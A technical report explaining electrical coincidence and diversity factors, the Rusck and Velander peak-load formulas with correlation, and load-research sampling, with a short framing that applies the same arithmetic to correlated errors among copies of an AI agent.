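# Coincidence and diversity factors as models for measuring correlated behavior among AI agents

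## What coincidence and diversity factors measure

Coincidence and diversity factors are ratios that electrical engineers use to estimate how much power a group of customers will draw at once. Customers mostly reach their peak use at different times, so the group's combined peak is lower than the sum of the individual peaks. The coincidence factor is the combined peak divided by that sum, and it is never more than 1. The diversity factor is the reciprocal, so it is at least 1. Engineers use these numbers to size cables and transformers. The same arithmetic could in principle describe any group whose members sometimes do the same thing at the same time, including a population of AI agents.

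NIE Networks (2022), which runs the electricity network in Northern Ireland, gives each new home a connection that can carry about 18 kVA. (Kilovolt-amperes measure the load that a cable or transformer has to carry; a home's load in kVA is slightly higher than its load in kilowatts.) Twenty-five such connections add up to 450 kVA. But a household rarely switches on enough at once to use its whole connection, and the company's planning software assigns a single detached house a load of 5.3 kVA. Twenty-five times that is 132.5 kVA, but the software allows only 80 kVA for 25 detached houses together.

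The drop from 450 to 132.5 kVA happens inside each house, because nobody runs the oven, the shower and every heater together. The drop from 132.5 to 80 kVA happens between houses, because neighbours peak at different times. These are planning values for homes with traditional loads, and NIE Networks published them in a consultation on replacing those values as electric cars and heat pumps spread. A street cable that is too small overheats, but one built for 450 kVA would cost far more than the street needs. The Electrical Installation Guide's *Power loading of an installation* calls designing to the plain sum of all loads "extravagantly uneconomical, and bad engineering practice".

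### Demand, peaks and the ratio between them

Electricity use varies from second to second, so engineers mostly work with demand, which is the load averaged over a fixed interval, often 15 minutes. In *EE455 Introduction to Energy Distribution Systems*, a lecture at Iowa State University, Wang tells students to state the interval whenever they quote a demand, and also the period when they quote a maximum, as in "the 15-minute maximum demand for the week was 150 kW". *UFC 3-501-03N Load Demand Analyses* (2009), from the US military's Tri-Service Electrical Working Group, likewise treats maximum demand as a value over 5, 15 or 30 minutes, distinct from the momentary peak.

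The coincidence factor depends on the interval over which demand is averaged. A 3 kW kettle that boils for three minutes adds only 0.6 kW to a 15-minute demand. If two neighbours boil their kettles ten minutes apart, the kettles are never on together, but both can fall in the same 15-minute interval and count as simultaneous. If the interval is the whole day, each customer has only one demand figure, so all the peaks coincide and the coincidence factor is exactly 1 whatever the customers did. Comparing two coincidence factors can therefore be misleading if their intervals differ.

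An individual peak is the highest demand of one customer or device in the period, whenever it occurs. The combined peak is the highest value that the group's total demand reaches in the same period. If Lᵢ(t) is the demand of customer i in interval t, then

coincidence factor = max over t of [ΣᵢLᵢ(t)] ÷ Σᵢ[max over t of Lᵢ(t)].

The numerator of the coincidence factor is the peak of the customers' combined load, and the denominator is the sum of their individual peaks. The combined load in any interval cannot exceed that sum, so the factor is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if all customers peak in the same interval. If no customer feeds power back into the network, the combined peak is at least as high as the largest individual peak, so the factor for N customers cannot fall below 1/N.

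Electropedia's *coincidence factor* (1973), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives the same ratio and requires anyone using the term to specify the level of the system it relates to. In the street example, appliances within a house have one coincidence factor, houses on a cable have another, and a substation that feeds many cables has a third, so a figure for one level is wrong at another.

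For the 25 houses, the coincidence factor is 80/132.5, or about 0.60, and the diversity factor is about 1.66. Planners often prefer to state the result per customer. After-diversity maximum demand (ADMD) is the combined peak divided by the number of customers, for a group large enough to reflect the differences in when customers peak. Here it is 3.2 kVA per house, which equals the coincidence factor times the average individual peak.

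ADMD needs a large group because the coincidence factor falls as the group grows. The British network operator SP Energy Networks provides its *ADMD calculator* for developments of 20 or more houses. In Australia, Western Power's *Maximum Demand Calculator* gives the design figure as an average per dwelling, and Western Power warns developers not to use it for any one customer's maximum. NIE Networks uses the term more loosely, applying it to a single house, where there is no group to create diversity.

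### A name with two meanings

The IEC's Electropedia entry *diversity factor* (1973) defines the term as "the reciprocal of the coincidence factor". Electrical Installation Guide's *Estimation of actual maximum kVA demand* quotes both IEC definitions but notes that in practice most people say "diversity factor" for the ratio that is at most 1, which is the coincidence factor. Its own table lists a "diversity factor" of 0.38 for an apartment block with 50 or more consumers. NIE Networks similarly describes other operators as applying "a diversity of 0.5" to car chargers. In continental Europe, the coincidence factor is also commonly called the simultaneity factor, as in Phase to Phase's *Load and Generation*, a Dutch textbook chapter.

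Some sources also use "diversity" more loosely. *Demand factor*, a page on the trade site Electrical Engineering Portal, uses "70% diversity" to mean that a device runs at its full load for 70% of the time it is connected. This describes a single device rather than a group.

In this report, the coincidence factor is the ratio of the combined peak to the sum of the individual peaks, which cannot exceed 1, and the diversity factor is its reciprocal. In other sources, whether a figure is above or below 1 usually shows which factor it is. Applying a factor the wrong way round gives a combined peak larger than the sum of the individual peaks, which is impossible, so the mistake is easy to catch.

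### Four customers on one transformer

Wang considers one distribution transformer, the unit that steps the voltage down for a few homes, serving four customers for one day. Meters record each customer's demand every 15 minutes. Customer 1 peaks at 13:15, at 6.18 kW. The example in Wang's slides comes from William Kersting's textbook *Distribution System Modeling and Analysis*, where the other three customers peak at 6.82, 4.93 and 7.05 kW, each at a different time of day.

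The sum of the individual peaks is

6.18 + 6.82 + 4.93 + 7.05 = 24.98 kW.

The combined peak is the highest of the 96 quarter-hour totals of the four customers' demands. It is 16.16 kW and occurs at 17:30. The coincidence factor is therefore 16.16/24.98, or 0.65, and the diversity factor is 24.98/16.16, or 1.55. The load diversity is 8.82 kW, the amount by which the sum of the customers' individual peaks exceeds the peak load on the transformer.

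The group peaked at 17:30, more than four hours after customer 1. A group's peak need not coincide with any particular member's, and someone who watched only customer 1 would have got the time of the group's peak wrong. The lowest factor possible with these four peaks is 7.05/24.98, or 0.28, which would require the other three customers to draw nothing while customer 4 peaked. The factor of 0.65 is therefore near the middle of the possible range. It comes from one day with four customers, and a colder day could give a different factor.

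The demand factor and the load factor can each describe a single customer, whereas the coincidence factor is always 1 for a single customer and therefore uninformative. Electropedia's *demand factor* (1973) defines the demand factor as maximum demand divided by total installed load. In the same data, customer 1 has a demand factor of 6.18/35, or about 0.18, if that customer's appliances add up to the 35 kW that Wang assumes. The load factor is average demand divided by maximum demand, and Electropedia's *load factor* (1973) gives an equivalent definition. Customer 1 used 58.96 kWh over the day, an average of 2.46 kW, which gives a load factor of 0.40.

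### Models, agents and instances

Wang's four customers are separate households with their own habits. AI agents may instead be copies of one another, so the terms for describing a group of them need to specify what its members share.

A model is a trained neural network, in effect a very large set of numbers that turns an input, usually text, into an output. An agent is a model together with software that lets it act over many steps, such as by running code, sending messages, placing orders or changing files. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and its own context, which is the instructions and data available to it. Many thousands of instances may share one model. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer is the one that runs agents for itself or its customers. One company can be both, and many deployers can use the same developer's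 model in their products.

Sharing a model makes it plausible that instances' actions are correlated. Two instances are correlated in some action when learning that one took it makes it more likely that the other did. Instances that share a model can still act differently because their tasks and contexts differ. Even the same prompt can lead to different actions, because most systems choose their words partly at random.

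This effect can be large. Suppose each of two instances wrongly deletes a file on one day in 100. If they are independent, both do it on the same day about once in 10,000 days. If whatever causes one to do it always causes the other to do it too, both do it on the same day once in 100 days. Each instance has the same error rate in both cases, so testing one agent alone cannot distinguish the two cases, just as metering one house cannot give the coincidence factor of the street.

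Correlation and coincidence are closely related but different. Phase to Phase describes household loads as dependent on one another over a whole day, since nearly everyone uses little at four in the morning and more in the evening, but as roughly independent within a single hour. A shared timetable is enough to make peaks occur closer together. Predicting what happens on an unusual day also depends a good deal on whether the members' behavior is still linked once the hour is known.

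### Why members of a group act together

A common cause is a single event that affects every member of a group, even if the members have no contact with each other and differ in design. A cold evening, for example, starts heat pumps of every make. Phase to Phase identifies low temperatures and power cuts as events that affect all homes at once, and expects drivers plugging in their cars after work to have much the same effect. For agents, the event might be the failure of an online service they all call, or a news item they all read.

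A shared design makes copies respond to the same input in the same way, but it doesn't determine when they respond. Two instances of one model may misread the same kind of invoice identically, one in March and the other in June, and a coincidence factor with a 15-minute interval would not register the shared error. The errors coincide when the same input reaches all the copies together. Street lighting is a harmless example of this. The lamps are alike, dusk reaches them all at about the same time, and Phase to Phase puts the coincidence factor for public lighting at approximately 1.

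Reliability engineers often count a shared design flaw as one more common cause. Electropedia (2015), for example, defines *diverse redundancy* as building backup functions from different designs or resources so that common-cause failures become less likely. (The entry gives "diversity" as a synonym, which adds another meaning of the word: difference in how things are made, rather than in when they peak.) For agents, it helps to distinguish shared design flaws from other common causes because the remedies differ. Replacing half the instances with another developer's model might help against a shared misreading, but it would do nothing about an outage at a service that both models depend on.

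The remaining route is communication, in which one member acts or proposes to act, and others hear of it and follow. Households on a transformer rarely coordinate their electricity use this way, and the standard ratios were not designed for it. Agents can message each other or read and write the same files, so one instance's mistaken conclusion can become another's starting point. Actions that spread this way tend to occur in sequence, at a pace set by the channel, whereas a common cause would produce them all at once. Communication can also lower the coincidence factor by letting members arrange to act at different times.

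A coincidence factor of 0.65 is not enough to identify what produced it. A utility can tolerate this ambiguity if it has years of readings from similar streets and expects next winter to resemble the last. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for a new kind of population, such as AI agents, because a group that has looked independent for months may not yet have received an input that all its members handle badly.

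Another, simpler obstacle is that a utility can meter both the houses and the transformer, while the records of agents' actions may be scattered among many deployers and developers. What would the same ratio be for a population of AI agents, with counts of instances taking an action in place of kilowatts, and who could measure it?

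## How the factor falls as the group grows, and how it sets equipment size

A planner may know the coincidence factor for four homes but need it for 50, or for a street that hasn't been built and so can't be metered. Engineers therefore rely on formulas for how the factor changes with group size. Bary (1945), an engineer at the Philadelphia Electric Company, showed in *Coincidence-Factor Relationships of Electric-Service-Load Characteristics* that the factor depends in practice on the number of consumers and their load factors (average demand divided by maximum demand). Gust, Schlueter and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Electricity Distribution Networks*, describe the curve that planners have long observed, in which the factor is 1 for a single consumer, drops quickly as the first few others join, and then flattens towards a limit. Rusck derived a formula for this curve in 1956, in the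 journal of the Swedish manufacturer ASEA, and planners still use it.

### Rusck's formula for independent homes

Take N homes that are statistically alike. Each has an average demand μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how far its demand typically strays from the average. In this theory a peak is a high percentile of demand and not the single highest reading:

peak of one home = μ + Kσ.

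K is the number of standard deviations between the average and the peak. If demand follows a normal distribution, K = 3 puts the peak at the 99.87th percentile, so hourly readings would exceed it in about 11 hours of the year.

Averages simply add, so N homes together draw Nμ on average. Fluctuations add more slowly, because one home's high demand often meets another's low demand. For independent homes the variances add, a variance being the square of a standard deviation. The group's variance is Nσ², so its standard deviation is √N·σ, and 50 homes together fluctuate only about seven times as much as one. This gives

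combined peak = Nμ + K√N·σ

sum of individual peaks = N(μ + Kσ).

Dividing one by the other gives the coincidence factor c(N). With c∞ standing for μ/(μ + Kσ), the average demand over the peak demand, the result is Rusck's formula:

c(N) = c∞ + (1 − c∞)/√N.

As N grows, the second term vanishes and the factor approaches c∞. Only the share of each home's peak that comes from fluctuation, 1 − c∞, shrinks as homes join. The load factor of one home is also c∞, if the average and the peak cover the same period. So the formula accounts for both relationships Bary found, that the factor falls with the number of consumers and that it is higher for consumers with a high load factor.

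Suppose that 50 homes each have a peak of 10 kW and an average of 3 kW, so c∞ = 0.3. Their individual peaks add up to 500 kW. If the homes are independent, the coincidence factor is 0.3 + 0.7/√50, or about 0.40, and the combined peak is about 200 kW. The homes' average demand accounts for 150 kW of that, and the other 50 kW comes from fluctuations that do not cancel out.

The factor falls fastest when the group is small. Growing from one home to four lowers it from 1 to 0.65, while growing from 100 homes to 400 lowers it only from 0.37 to 0.335.

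The formula is least reliable for small groups, because a single home's demand is far from normally distributed. A normal distribution with an average of 3 kW and a 99.87th percentile of 10 kW would be negative about a tenth of the time, which is impossible for a home that only consumes. Adding many independent loads brings the total closer to a normal distribution, but a single street cable may not serve enough homes for that. Phase to Phase cites a 2011 study that found that, around the time of peak load, 20% of connections accounted for half the peak.

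### Velander's formula, with annual energy as the input

Rusck's formula needs the average and the peak demand of a typical home. A utility may know neither, but it bills its customers for energy and so knows what they consume in a year. Velander had proposed a formula in 1935 that starts from this figure:

P = aE + b√E.

Here P is the peak in kilowatts, E is the annual energy in kilowatt-hours, and a and b are constants that planners fit to measurements for each type of customer.

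Fürst, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Peak Load Estimation from Single and Multiple Consumer Categories*, show how this follows from the same reasoning as Rusck's. Average demand is energy divided by time, so μ = E/T, where T is the 8,760 hours in a year. They then assume that the variance of demand is proportional to its average, σ² = q²μ, with the same q for all customers of a type. A home that uses four times as much energy then has fluctuations twice as large. Putting both into μ + Kσ gives

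P = E/T + Kq√(E/T),

which is Velander's formula with a = 1/T and b = Kq/√T. In practice planners fit a and b to measured peaks, and Fürst and colleagues note that this works substantially better for loads that are not normal than computing the constants from the mean and variance.

Velander's formula works for a group as well as a single home. When loads are independent, their energies and variances both add, so a planner can treat the group as one large customer and enter its total energy. Phase to Phase uses a = 0.00023 and b = 0.023 in an example with homes that consume 4,500 kWh a year. One such home averages 1.04 kW and peaks at 2.6 kW, so c∞ is 0.4. Fifty of them consume 225,000 kWh a year, and the formula gives a group peak of 51.8 + 10.9 = 62.7 kW. That is 49% of the sum of the individual peaks, the same percentage that Rusck's formula gives.

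Shi, Heres and Tindemans (2025), in *Scalable quantile predictions of peak loads for non-residential customer segments*, tested Velander's formula on large Dutch customers (government offices, financial holding companies and industry). They had three years of readings at 15-minute intervals, for roughly 700 to 960 customers per segment and year. They fitted a separate curve for each quantile of the peak, so that a planner could read off, say, the peak that 80% of customers with a given consumption stay below. When constants fitted on one year's data were used to predict the next year's peaks, the loss was less than 1% higher than with constants fitted on the next year's own data. This suggests that old constants can be reused in ordinary years, but Shi and colleagues also cite a study of a residential district that needed new constants after a winter of abnormal weather.

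Velander's formula fits their results for groups less well. It predicts that two or three customers together will have the same peak as one customer with the same total consumption, but the groups tended to have a higher peak. Shi and colleagues leave the explanation to further work. Positive correlation between customers would produce this pattern, but so would small customers whose demand is more erratic than the formula allows.

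### What correlation does to the curve

Customers' demands for power cannot be independent over a whole year. If they were, their fluctuations would cancel out almost entirely in a large town, and the town would draw about the same power at four in the morning as at six in the evening.

Fürst and colleagues therefore keep the rest of Rusck's derivation and let every pair of homes have the same correlation ρ. The variance of the total now has a contribution from each home and one from each pair. There are N homes, each contributing σ², and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each contributing ρσ². The group's variance is

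Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ²[1 + ρ(N − 1)].

Taking the square root and dividing by the sum of the individual peaks, as before, gives

c(N) = c∞ + (1 − c∞)√((1 + ρ(N − 1))/N).

With ρ = 0 this is Rusck's formula. With ρ = 1 the square root equals 1, and so does the factor, whatever the size of the group. For anything in between, the expression under the root approaches ρ as N grows, and the factor levels off at

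c∞ + (1 − c∞)√ρ.

No group, however large, gets below this floor. Each home's fluctuation can be split into a private part and a part that all the homes share, with the shared part making up a fraction ρ of the variance. The private parts cancel as more homes join, but adding homes doesn't reduce the shared part because it moves every home in the same direction at the same time.

For the 50 homes with 10 kW peaks, a correlation of 0.2 raises the factor from 0.40 to 0.63 and the combined peak from 200 to 313 kW. The table below lists the factor for other group sizes, all with c∞ = 0.3.

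| Number of homes | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| No limit | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the first 50 homes provide nearly all the benefit of diversity, and adding another 450 lowers the factor by only about 0.01. The fluctuations of those 50 homes cancel no better than those of five independent homes. The same algebra applies to the errors of AI models.

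Measurements on small groups can look consistent with independence and still give a large error when someone extrapolates them to a big group. A correlation of 0.05 raises the factor by about 5% in a group of five homes, which a planner could easily put down to chance, but by 39% in a group of 500. The square root in the formula makes this worse, because the first few hundredths of correlation raise the floor most. Increasing the correlation from 0 to 0.05 raises the floor by 0.16, while increasing it from 0.20 to 0.25 adds only 0.04.

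The size of ρ also depends on the averaging period. Fürst and colleagues average over the whole year, so routines that households share, such as cooking in the evening and heating in winter, appear as correlation. Phase to Phase averages over the peak hours only, so its homes average 1.04 kW, whereas 4,500 kWh spread over a year comes to 0.51 kW. This peak-hour average already includes the evening rise, so the remaining variation is more plausibly independent from home to home.

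Both descriptions can give the same limit for a large group. For example, c∞ = 0.3 with a correlation of 0.2 has the same limit as c∞ = 0.61 with no correlation. But a planner who takes c∞ from yearly averages and then assumes independence gets a limit of 0.3, which in this example is about half of what the group will draw. Phase to Phase puts c∞ at about 0.2 in most practical cases, although its example uses 0.4, so a published value needs to be reported with its averaging period and customer type.

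### A test on houses in Gothenburg

Fürst and colleagues compared the formulas using data from one- and two-family houses in Gothenburg, Sweden. They chose 100 houses with each of three kinds of heating and collected three years of hourly smart meter readings. After removing faulty meters, they had 89 houses with direct electric heating, 87 with ground-source heat pumps and 41 with district heating, which brings hot water from a central plant.

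For each kind of heating and each group size, they drew 1,000 random groups of houses and computed the coincidence factor directly from the readings, using the 99.87th percentile as the peak. They then fitted both formulas to these factors. Rusck's formula could not match the measured curve. Adding the correlation term reduced the average percentage error in the factor by 76–96%, depending on the kind of heating.

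The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new formula. Rusck's formula is the special case ρ = 0, so a version with ρ free to vary will nearly always fit better, and Fürst and colleagues judged the fit on the same houses they had used to estimate the parameters. The 1,000 groups also overlap. The district-heating category has only 41 houses, so any two groups of 35 share at least 29. Still, a useless extra parameter would not remove three-quarters or more of the error. The test is good evidence that these houses were correlated and that the curve has the shape the formula predicts, but weaker evidence of how well the fitted values would predict the load of another street.

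Using the measured factor for each group size directly, with no formula, gave the best fit, as one would expect. But this method requires a separate number for every group size and cannot give a factor for a group larger than the sample. The formula with correlation needs two numbers and extends to any size.

Planners often estimate the combined peak of several customer classes by adding the peaks of the individual classes. This is correct only if all the classes peak at the same time. Fürst and colleagues mixed equal numbers of houses from the three categories and found that adding the peaks overestimated the combined peak by 3–34%.

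Their alternative treats the classes as they treated the homes. The averages add, and the fluctuations combine according to the correlation between classes. For two classes A and B,

combined peak = μA + μB + K√(σA² + σB² + 2ρσAσB),

where each μ and σ now describes the total load of a class. Suppose that each class has an average of 150 kW and a peak of 200 kW. Adding the peaks gives 400 kW. With a correlation of 0.5 between the classes the formula gives 387 kW, and with none it gives 371 kW. In Gothenburg this method, with the correlations estimated from the data, reduced the average overestimate to 0.2–3%.

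These are averages over many random groups. The scatter between groups was about the same with every method Fürst and colleagues used, and they traced most of it to the assumption that variance is proportional to average demand. Bias also remained in groups of fewer than five houses. A planner using the better formula will be more accurate across a city, but the estimate for a particular street may still be far off.

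### From a factor to a cable

Many planners never see these formulas, because they work from published tables. Electrical Installation Guide reproduces one from the French standard NFC 14-100, for apartments without electric heating. The last column below adds, for comparison, what Rusck's formula gives for the smallest number of apartments in each row, with c∞ = 0.28, which makes the two agree at 50 apartments:

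| Apartments | Factor in the French standard | Factor from Rusck's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 5–9 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 10–14 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 15–19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 20–24 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 25–29 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 30–34 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 35–39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 40–49 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 50 or more | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The standard sets a higher factor for small groups than Rusck's formula does, with 0.78 against 0.60 for five apartments. This extra margin is sensible because the normal distribution describes a handful of homes poorly. For apartments with electric storage heaters, the guide recommends a factor of 0.8 regardless of the number of consumers. The formula with correlation also predicts a factor that does not fall with group size for large groups of strongly correlated loads.

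In the guide's example, a five-storey block has 25 apartments with 6 kVA of installed load each, or 150 kVA in all. Multiplying by a factor of 0.46 gives a supply of 69 kVA. This factor applies to installed load, so it also covers the difference between each apartment's installed load and its actual peak. Applying it to measured individual peaks would count that difference twice and make the supply too small.

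Farther up the building, the cable serves fewer apartments and can be thinner, but the planner has to look up the factor again for each section. The top two floors have ten apartments with a combined 60 kVA, so at a factor of 0.63 their cable must carry 37.8 kVA. A proportional share of the building's 69 kVA would be only 27.6 kVA. Gust and colleagues encounter the same problem when they model whole networks, because the peaks on the branches no longer add up to the peak on the line that feeds them.

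Tables with steps can also give a larger group a lower combined peak. In the French table, nine apartments of 6 kVA need 42.1 kVA, while ten need 37.8 kVA. Adding an apartment cannot reduce the combined peak, so a careful designer would keep the larger figure.

The 50 homes with 10 kW peaks have an ADMD, or combined peak per home, of 4.0 kW if they are independent and 6.3 kW at a correlation of 0.2. A planner can simply multiply the ADMD by the number of homes, but this is safe only for groups close in size to the one used to derive the ADMD. If the homes are independent, a group of 500 has an ADMD of 3.3 kW. Using that value for ten of the same homes gives a combined peak of 33 kW, while the formula gives 52 kW. NIE Networks allows for this by lowering its value per home as the number of homes rises.

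The planner also chooses a percentile, which sets how often the load may exceed the design value. Phase to Phase compares K = 1, 2 and 3. The load stays below the design value about 85% of the time at K = 1 and about 97.5% at K = 2. For the 50 independent homes, moving from K = 3 to K = 2 lowers the combined peak from 200 to 183 kW. The coincidence factor still rises, from 0.40 to 0.48, because each home's individual peak falls proportionally more, from 10 to 7.7 kW. A factor calculated at one percentile is therefore wrong for peaks calculated at another. For example, applying the factor of 0.40 to the 7.7 kW peaks would give a combined peak of 153 kW, barely more than the average demand of the 50 homes.

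Bielecki notes in *Estimation of peak loads in residential electricity* that the method rests on two numbers, the factor for a given number of users and the peak of one user, and that both need revising as people acquire new appliances. A low factor can still leave a substantial load per user. *Coincidence Factors for Domestic EV Charging From Driving and Plug-In Behavior* (2021) puts the factor below 25% for more than 50 electric cars charging at 11 kW. That still allows up to 2.75 kW per car, not much less than the 3.2 kVA that NIE Networks allows for an entire detached house in a group of 25 with traditional loads.

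Planners can check a factor against a simulation. Storch, Niederle and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comparison of Simplified and Detailed Calculation Methods for Forecasting Load Development* for three typical urban grids in Germany, with the heat pumps and electric cars they expect by 2050. One method applied a separate coincidence curve to each type of load. Another, a Monte Carlo simulation, drew random demand profiles for the homes, chargers and heat pumps on 200 very cold days and calculated the flow through every cable. The coincidence curves gave higher loads on the equipment than the simulation did. Storch and colleagues recommend the curves where speed matters or a worst-case figure is enough. Loads in 2050 can't be measured yet, so this shows that the simple method is cautious compared with a detailed model, whose assumptions about how people will heat their homes and drive could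 be wrong.

### The cost of an error in each direction

If the correlation is 0.2, a planner who ignores diversity and provides 500 kW of capacity for the 50 homes has 60% more than the homes need. A planner who assumes independence provides 200 kW, and the peak exceeds that capacity by 57%.

Overestimating the coincidence factor costs money from the start. Gust and colleagues estimated how much by designing networks for a large sample of real service areas in Switzerland under different coincidence factors. Compared with present conditions, high coincidence raised the cost of a network by 84% on average and by 159% in the worst case. A planner who builds for high coincidence wastes roughly that extra amount if demand never becomes that coincident. The increase was larger for big networks and for rural ones with customers far apart. The size effect fits Rusck's curve, since larger groups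 normally have lower coincidence factors, which leaves more room for an increase.

Overestimates can persist because they cause no visible problems. *After-diversity electricity demand of Lochiel Park households*, a study of an energy-efficient development in South Australia, notes that the local design standard allows 4–10 kVA per dwelling, depending on floor area. It also notes that modern precincts with efficient homes and their own generation can need significantly less than older ones. According to the Scottish Government's *Electricity network constraints and the 2024 New Build Heat Standard*, the spread of heat pumps and car chargers has left the industry unsure what diversity to assume, so designs are conservative.

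An estimate that is too low causes no problems until the load arrives. Cables and transformers heat up slowly, so they can tolerate a brief overload, which is partly why Storch and colleagues use 10-minute averages. A longer overload can damage the equipment. Voltage also drops along a heavily loaded line, and the homes at the far end may get too little for their appliances to work properly. The utility then has to lay a parallel cable or move some of the homes to another line, which usually means digging up a street where people already live.

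This difference explains why planners tend to choose high values. A distribution network has to last more than 40 years, and Phase to Phase reports that designers increasingly protect themselves by choosing the thickest cables and largest transformers available for low-voltage networks, and by reserving space for more. NIE Networks (2023) adopted a similar policy after its consultation, and its design value for new homes now allows for the heat pumps and car chargers that owners may install over the coming decades.

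## How engineers collect the data behind the factor

To estimate a coincidence factor, a utility needs to know how much power its customers draw and when. An ordinary billing meter only adds up the energy used between readings, so utilities fit recording meters to a sample of customers, a practice called load research. These meters are expensive to buy and install, so much of the method is about getting a usable answer from a small sample.

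### The Finnish load research project

*Load research and load estimation in electricity distribution* (Seppälä, 1996) describes a project that 40 Finnish utilities began in 1983. They placed 573 recorders with nine groups of customers. Six of the groups were homes with different kinds of heating, and the others were farms, industry and services. Each recorder stored the customer's hourly consumption, usually on a portable memory that the utility took away to read.

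In stratified sampling, engineers group customers before choosing which ones to meter. If the members of a group use electricity in similar ways, a few meters are enough to describe the group, whereas a purely random sample of the same size might include hardly any homes with heat pumps. Seppälä wanted classes that varied little internally, matched the information in the utilities' billing databases, and weren't too numerous. He notes that people call this sorting more an art than a computation.

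Between 1986 and 1988 the project moved its recorders to new customers, mainly in industry and services. By 1992 it had analysed recordings from 667 customers and sorted them into 46 classes. It eventually recorded about 1,000 of Finland's roughly 2.5 million customers, or one in 2,500.

The analysts divided each customer's hourly consumption by the customer's annual consumption. For each class, they calculated the average and standard deviation of this ratio for every hour of the day, by month and type of day. A utility can apply the results to customers without recorders if it knows their class and annual consumption. Suppose that homes of one class using 10,000 kWh a year draw 3 kW on average at 18:00 on a January weekday. The model predicts 4.5 kW for a home of that class using 15,000 kWh. The prediction is biased if large consumers spread their use over the day differently from small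 ones. Seppälä accepts this bias because the method is inexpensive and practical.

The model also leaves out whether customers deviate from the average together. For the 50 homes with 10 kW peaks, a correlation of 0.2 raised the combined peak from 200 to 313 kW. The average and standard deviation for one home are the same with or without correlation, so an analyst can tell the two cases apart only by adding up the homes' original readings hour by hour.

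This matters most for electric heating. The Finnish model has no separate term for the weather, so the standard deviation includes the weather's effect. Seppälä considers a change of about 20 degrees Celsius within a few days normal in a Finnish winter, and such a change affects every heated home in the area at the same time.

### Clocks, intervals and the length of the record

Readings from different meters can be added only if the meters' clocks agree. Suppose two homes each draw 5 kW from 18:00 to 19:00 and nothing at other times. Their combined peak is 10 kW and their coincidence factor is 1. If one meter's clock is an hour slow, the recorded combined peak is 5 kW and the calculated factor is 0.5.

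Even when meter clocks are accurate, local time skips an hour in spring and repeats one in autumn. Becker, Smet and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of electric vehicles, heat pumps, and solar panels on low-voltage feeders*, analysed a year of smart-meter readings from Flanders in local time. They filled the missing spring hour with the previous hour's values and deleted the extra autumn hour. This hardly affects a study of winter peaks, but the data from all the meters need the same adjustment.

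The interval between readings has a larger effect, because a long interval averages out short peaks. Suppose six homes each draw a steady 1 kW, and during one hour each also runs a 9 kW electric shower for ten minutes. The table compares ten-minute and hourly readings when the showers run one after another and when they all run at once.

| | One after another, 10-minute readings | One after another, hourly readings | All at once, 10-minute readings | All at once, hourly readings |
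|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual peak | 10 kW | 2.5 kW | 10 kW | 2.5 kW |
| Combined peak | 15 kW | 15 kW | 60 kW | 15 kW |
| Coincidence factor | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the showers run one after another, the longer interval lowers the individual peaks but not the combined peak, so the factor rises from 0.25 to 1. The bigger problem for a planner is that hourly readings are the same in both cases, even though the cable carries 60 kW for ten minutes in one of them.

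The hourly average also understates how hot the cable gets, because heat losses rise with the square of the current. Over the hour, six simultaneous showers and the steady load heat the cable about 2.8 times as much as a constant 15 kW would. The Finnish project's hourly readings suited the country's electricity market, which calculates sales by the hour. Similar projects in Sweden and Norway took readings every 15 minutes.

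The record must also be long enough to contain the peak. For homes with neither a heat pump nor an electric car, Becker and colleagues found that the combined peak always fell between November and March, so six months of summer readings would have missed it. According to IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2020), a load research study has historically taken 18 to 24 months, on the assumption that it needs a full year of data. Even a full year contains only one winter, which may be mild.

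### How many meters are enough

Suppose that a utility wants the average demand of a customer class at the hour when its whole system peaks. If demand in that hour has average m and standard deviation s, a simple random sample of n customers gives the average with a 90% margin of error of about

1.645 × s/√n.

For the margin to be 10% of the average, n must be (16.45 × s/m)². If s equals m, the sample needs 271 meters. The size of the class doesn't appear in the formula, so a million homes need about as many meters as 50,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many meters. The ratio s/m is the coefficient of variation, and IEEE Power & Energy Magazine describes researchers using its value from one study to plan the next.

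The Finnish analysis averaged about 14 or 15 customers per class. If s equaled m, the margin would be about 43%. The narrow classes should have made s smaller, but a 10% margin with so few meters would require s to be about 23% of m. Dividing customers more finely makes each class more uniform but leaves fewer meters in each.

In the United States, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 gave load research a legal role. Seppälä credits the act with setting high expectations for the data behind a utility's proposals to raise rates or expand its system. Section 133 concerns information on the cost of serving customers, which depends partly on how much each customer class draws at the system's peak. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's rules for gathering and filing this information, *18 CFR Part 290*, date from 1979. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) names the electric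 utilities that were not exempt and specifies a 12-month reporting period.

A Florida state rule adopted in 1984 sets a numerical accuracy standard. According to Florida Power Corporation's *Load Research Study Results* (2001), the rule required the state's four major investor-owned utilities to sample every rate class that accounted for more than 1% of their annual retail sales every two years. The regulator had to approve the sampling plan. The studies had to be designed to estimate each class's demand at the summer and winter peaks, and its average demand at the twelve monthly peaks, to within 10% at 90% confidence.

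The company used 350 recording meters for more than 1.25 million residential customers. Half went to homes on a load-management rate and half to other homes, and each half was divided among detached houses, apartments and mobile homes. If a home dropped out, the company took the next one from a list of random alternates of the same type. To keep replacements to a minimum, it installed the meters without asking permission first.

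At the winter peak, the hour ending at 08:00 on 5 January 2001, the residential estimate was 5,303 MW with a margin of 6.3%. The smaller businesses in the General Service class had a margin of 17.2%, which missed the target. Their sample was larger, with 627 meters planned for about 112,000 customers, so the margin was probably wider because businesses differ more from one another than homes do.

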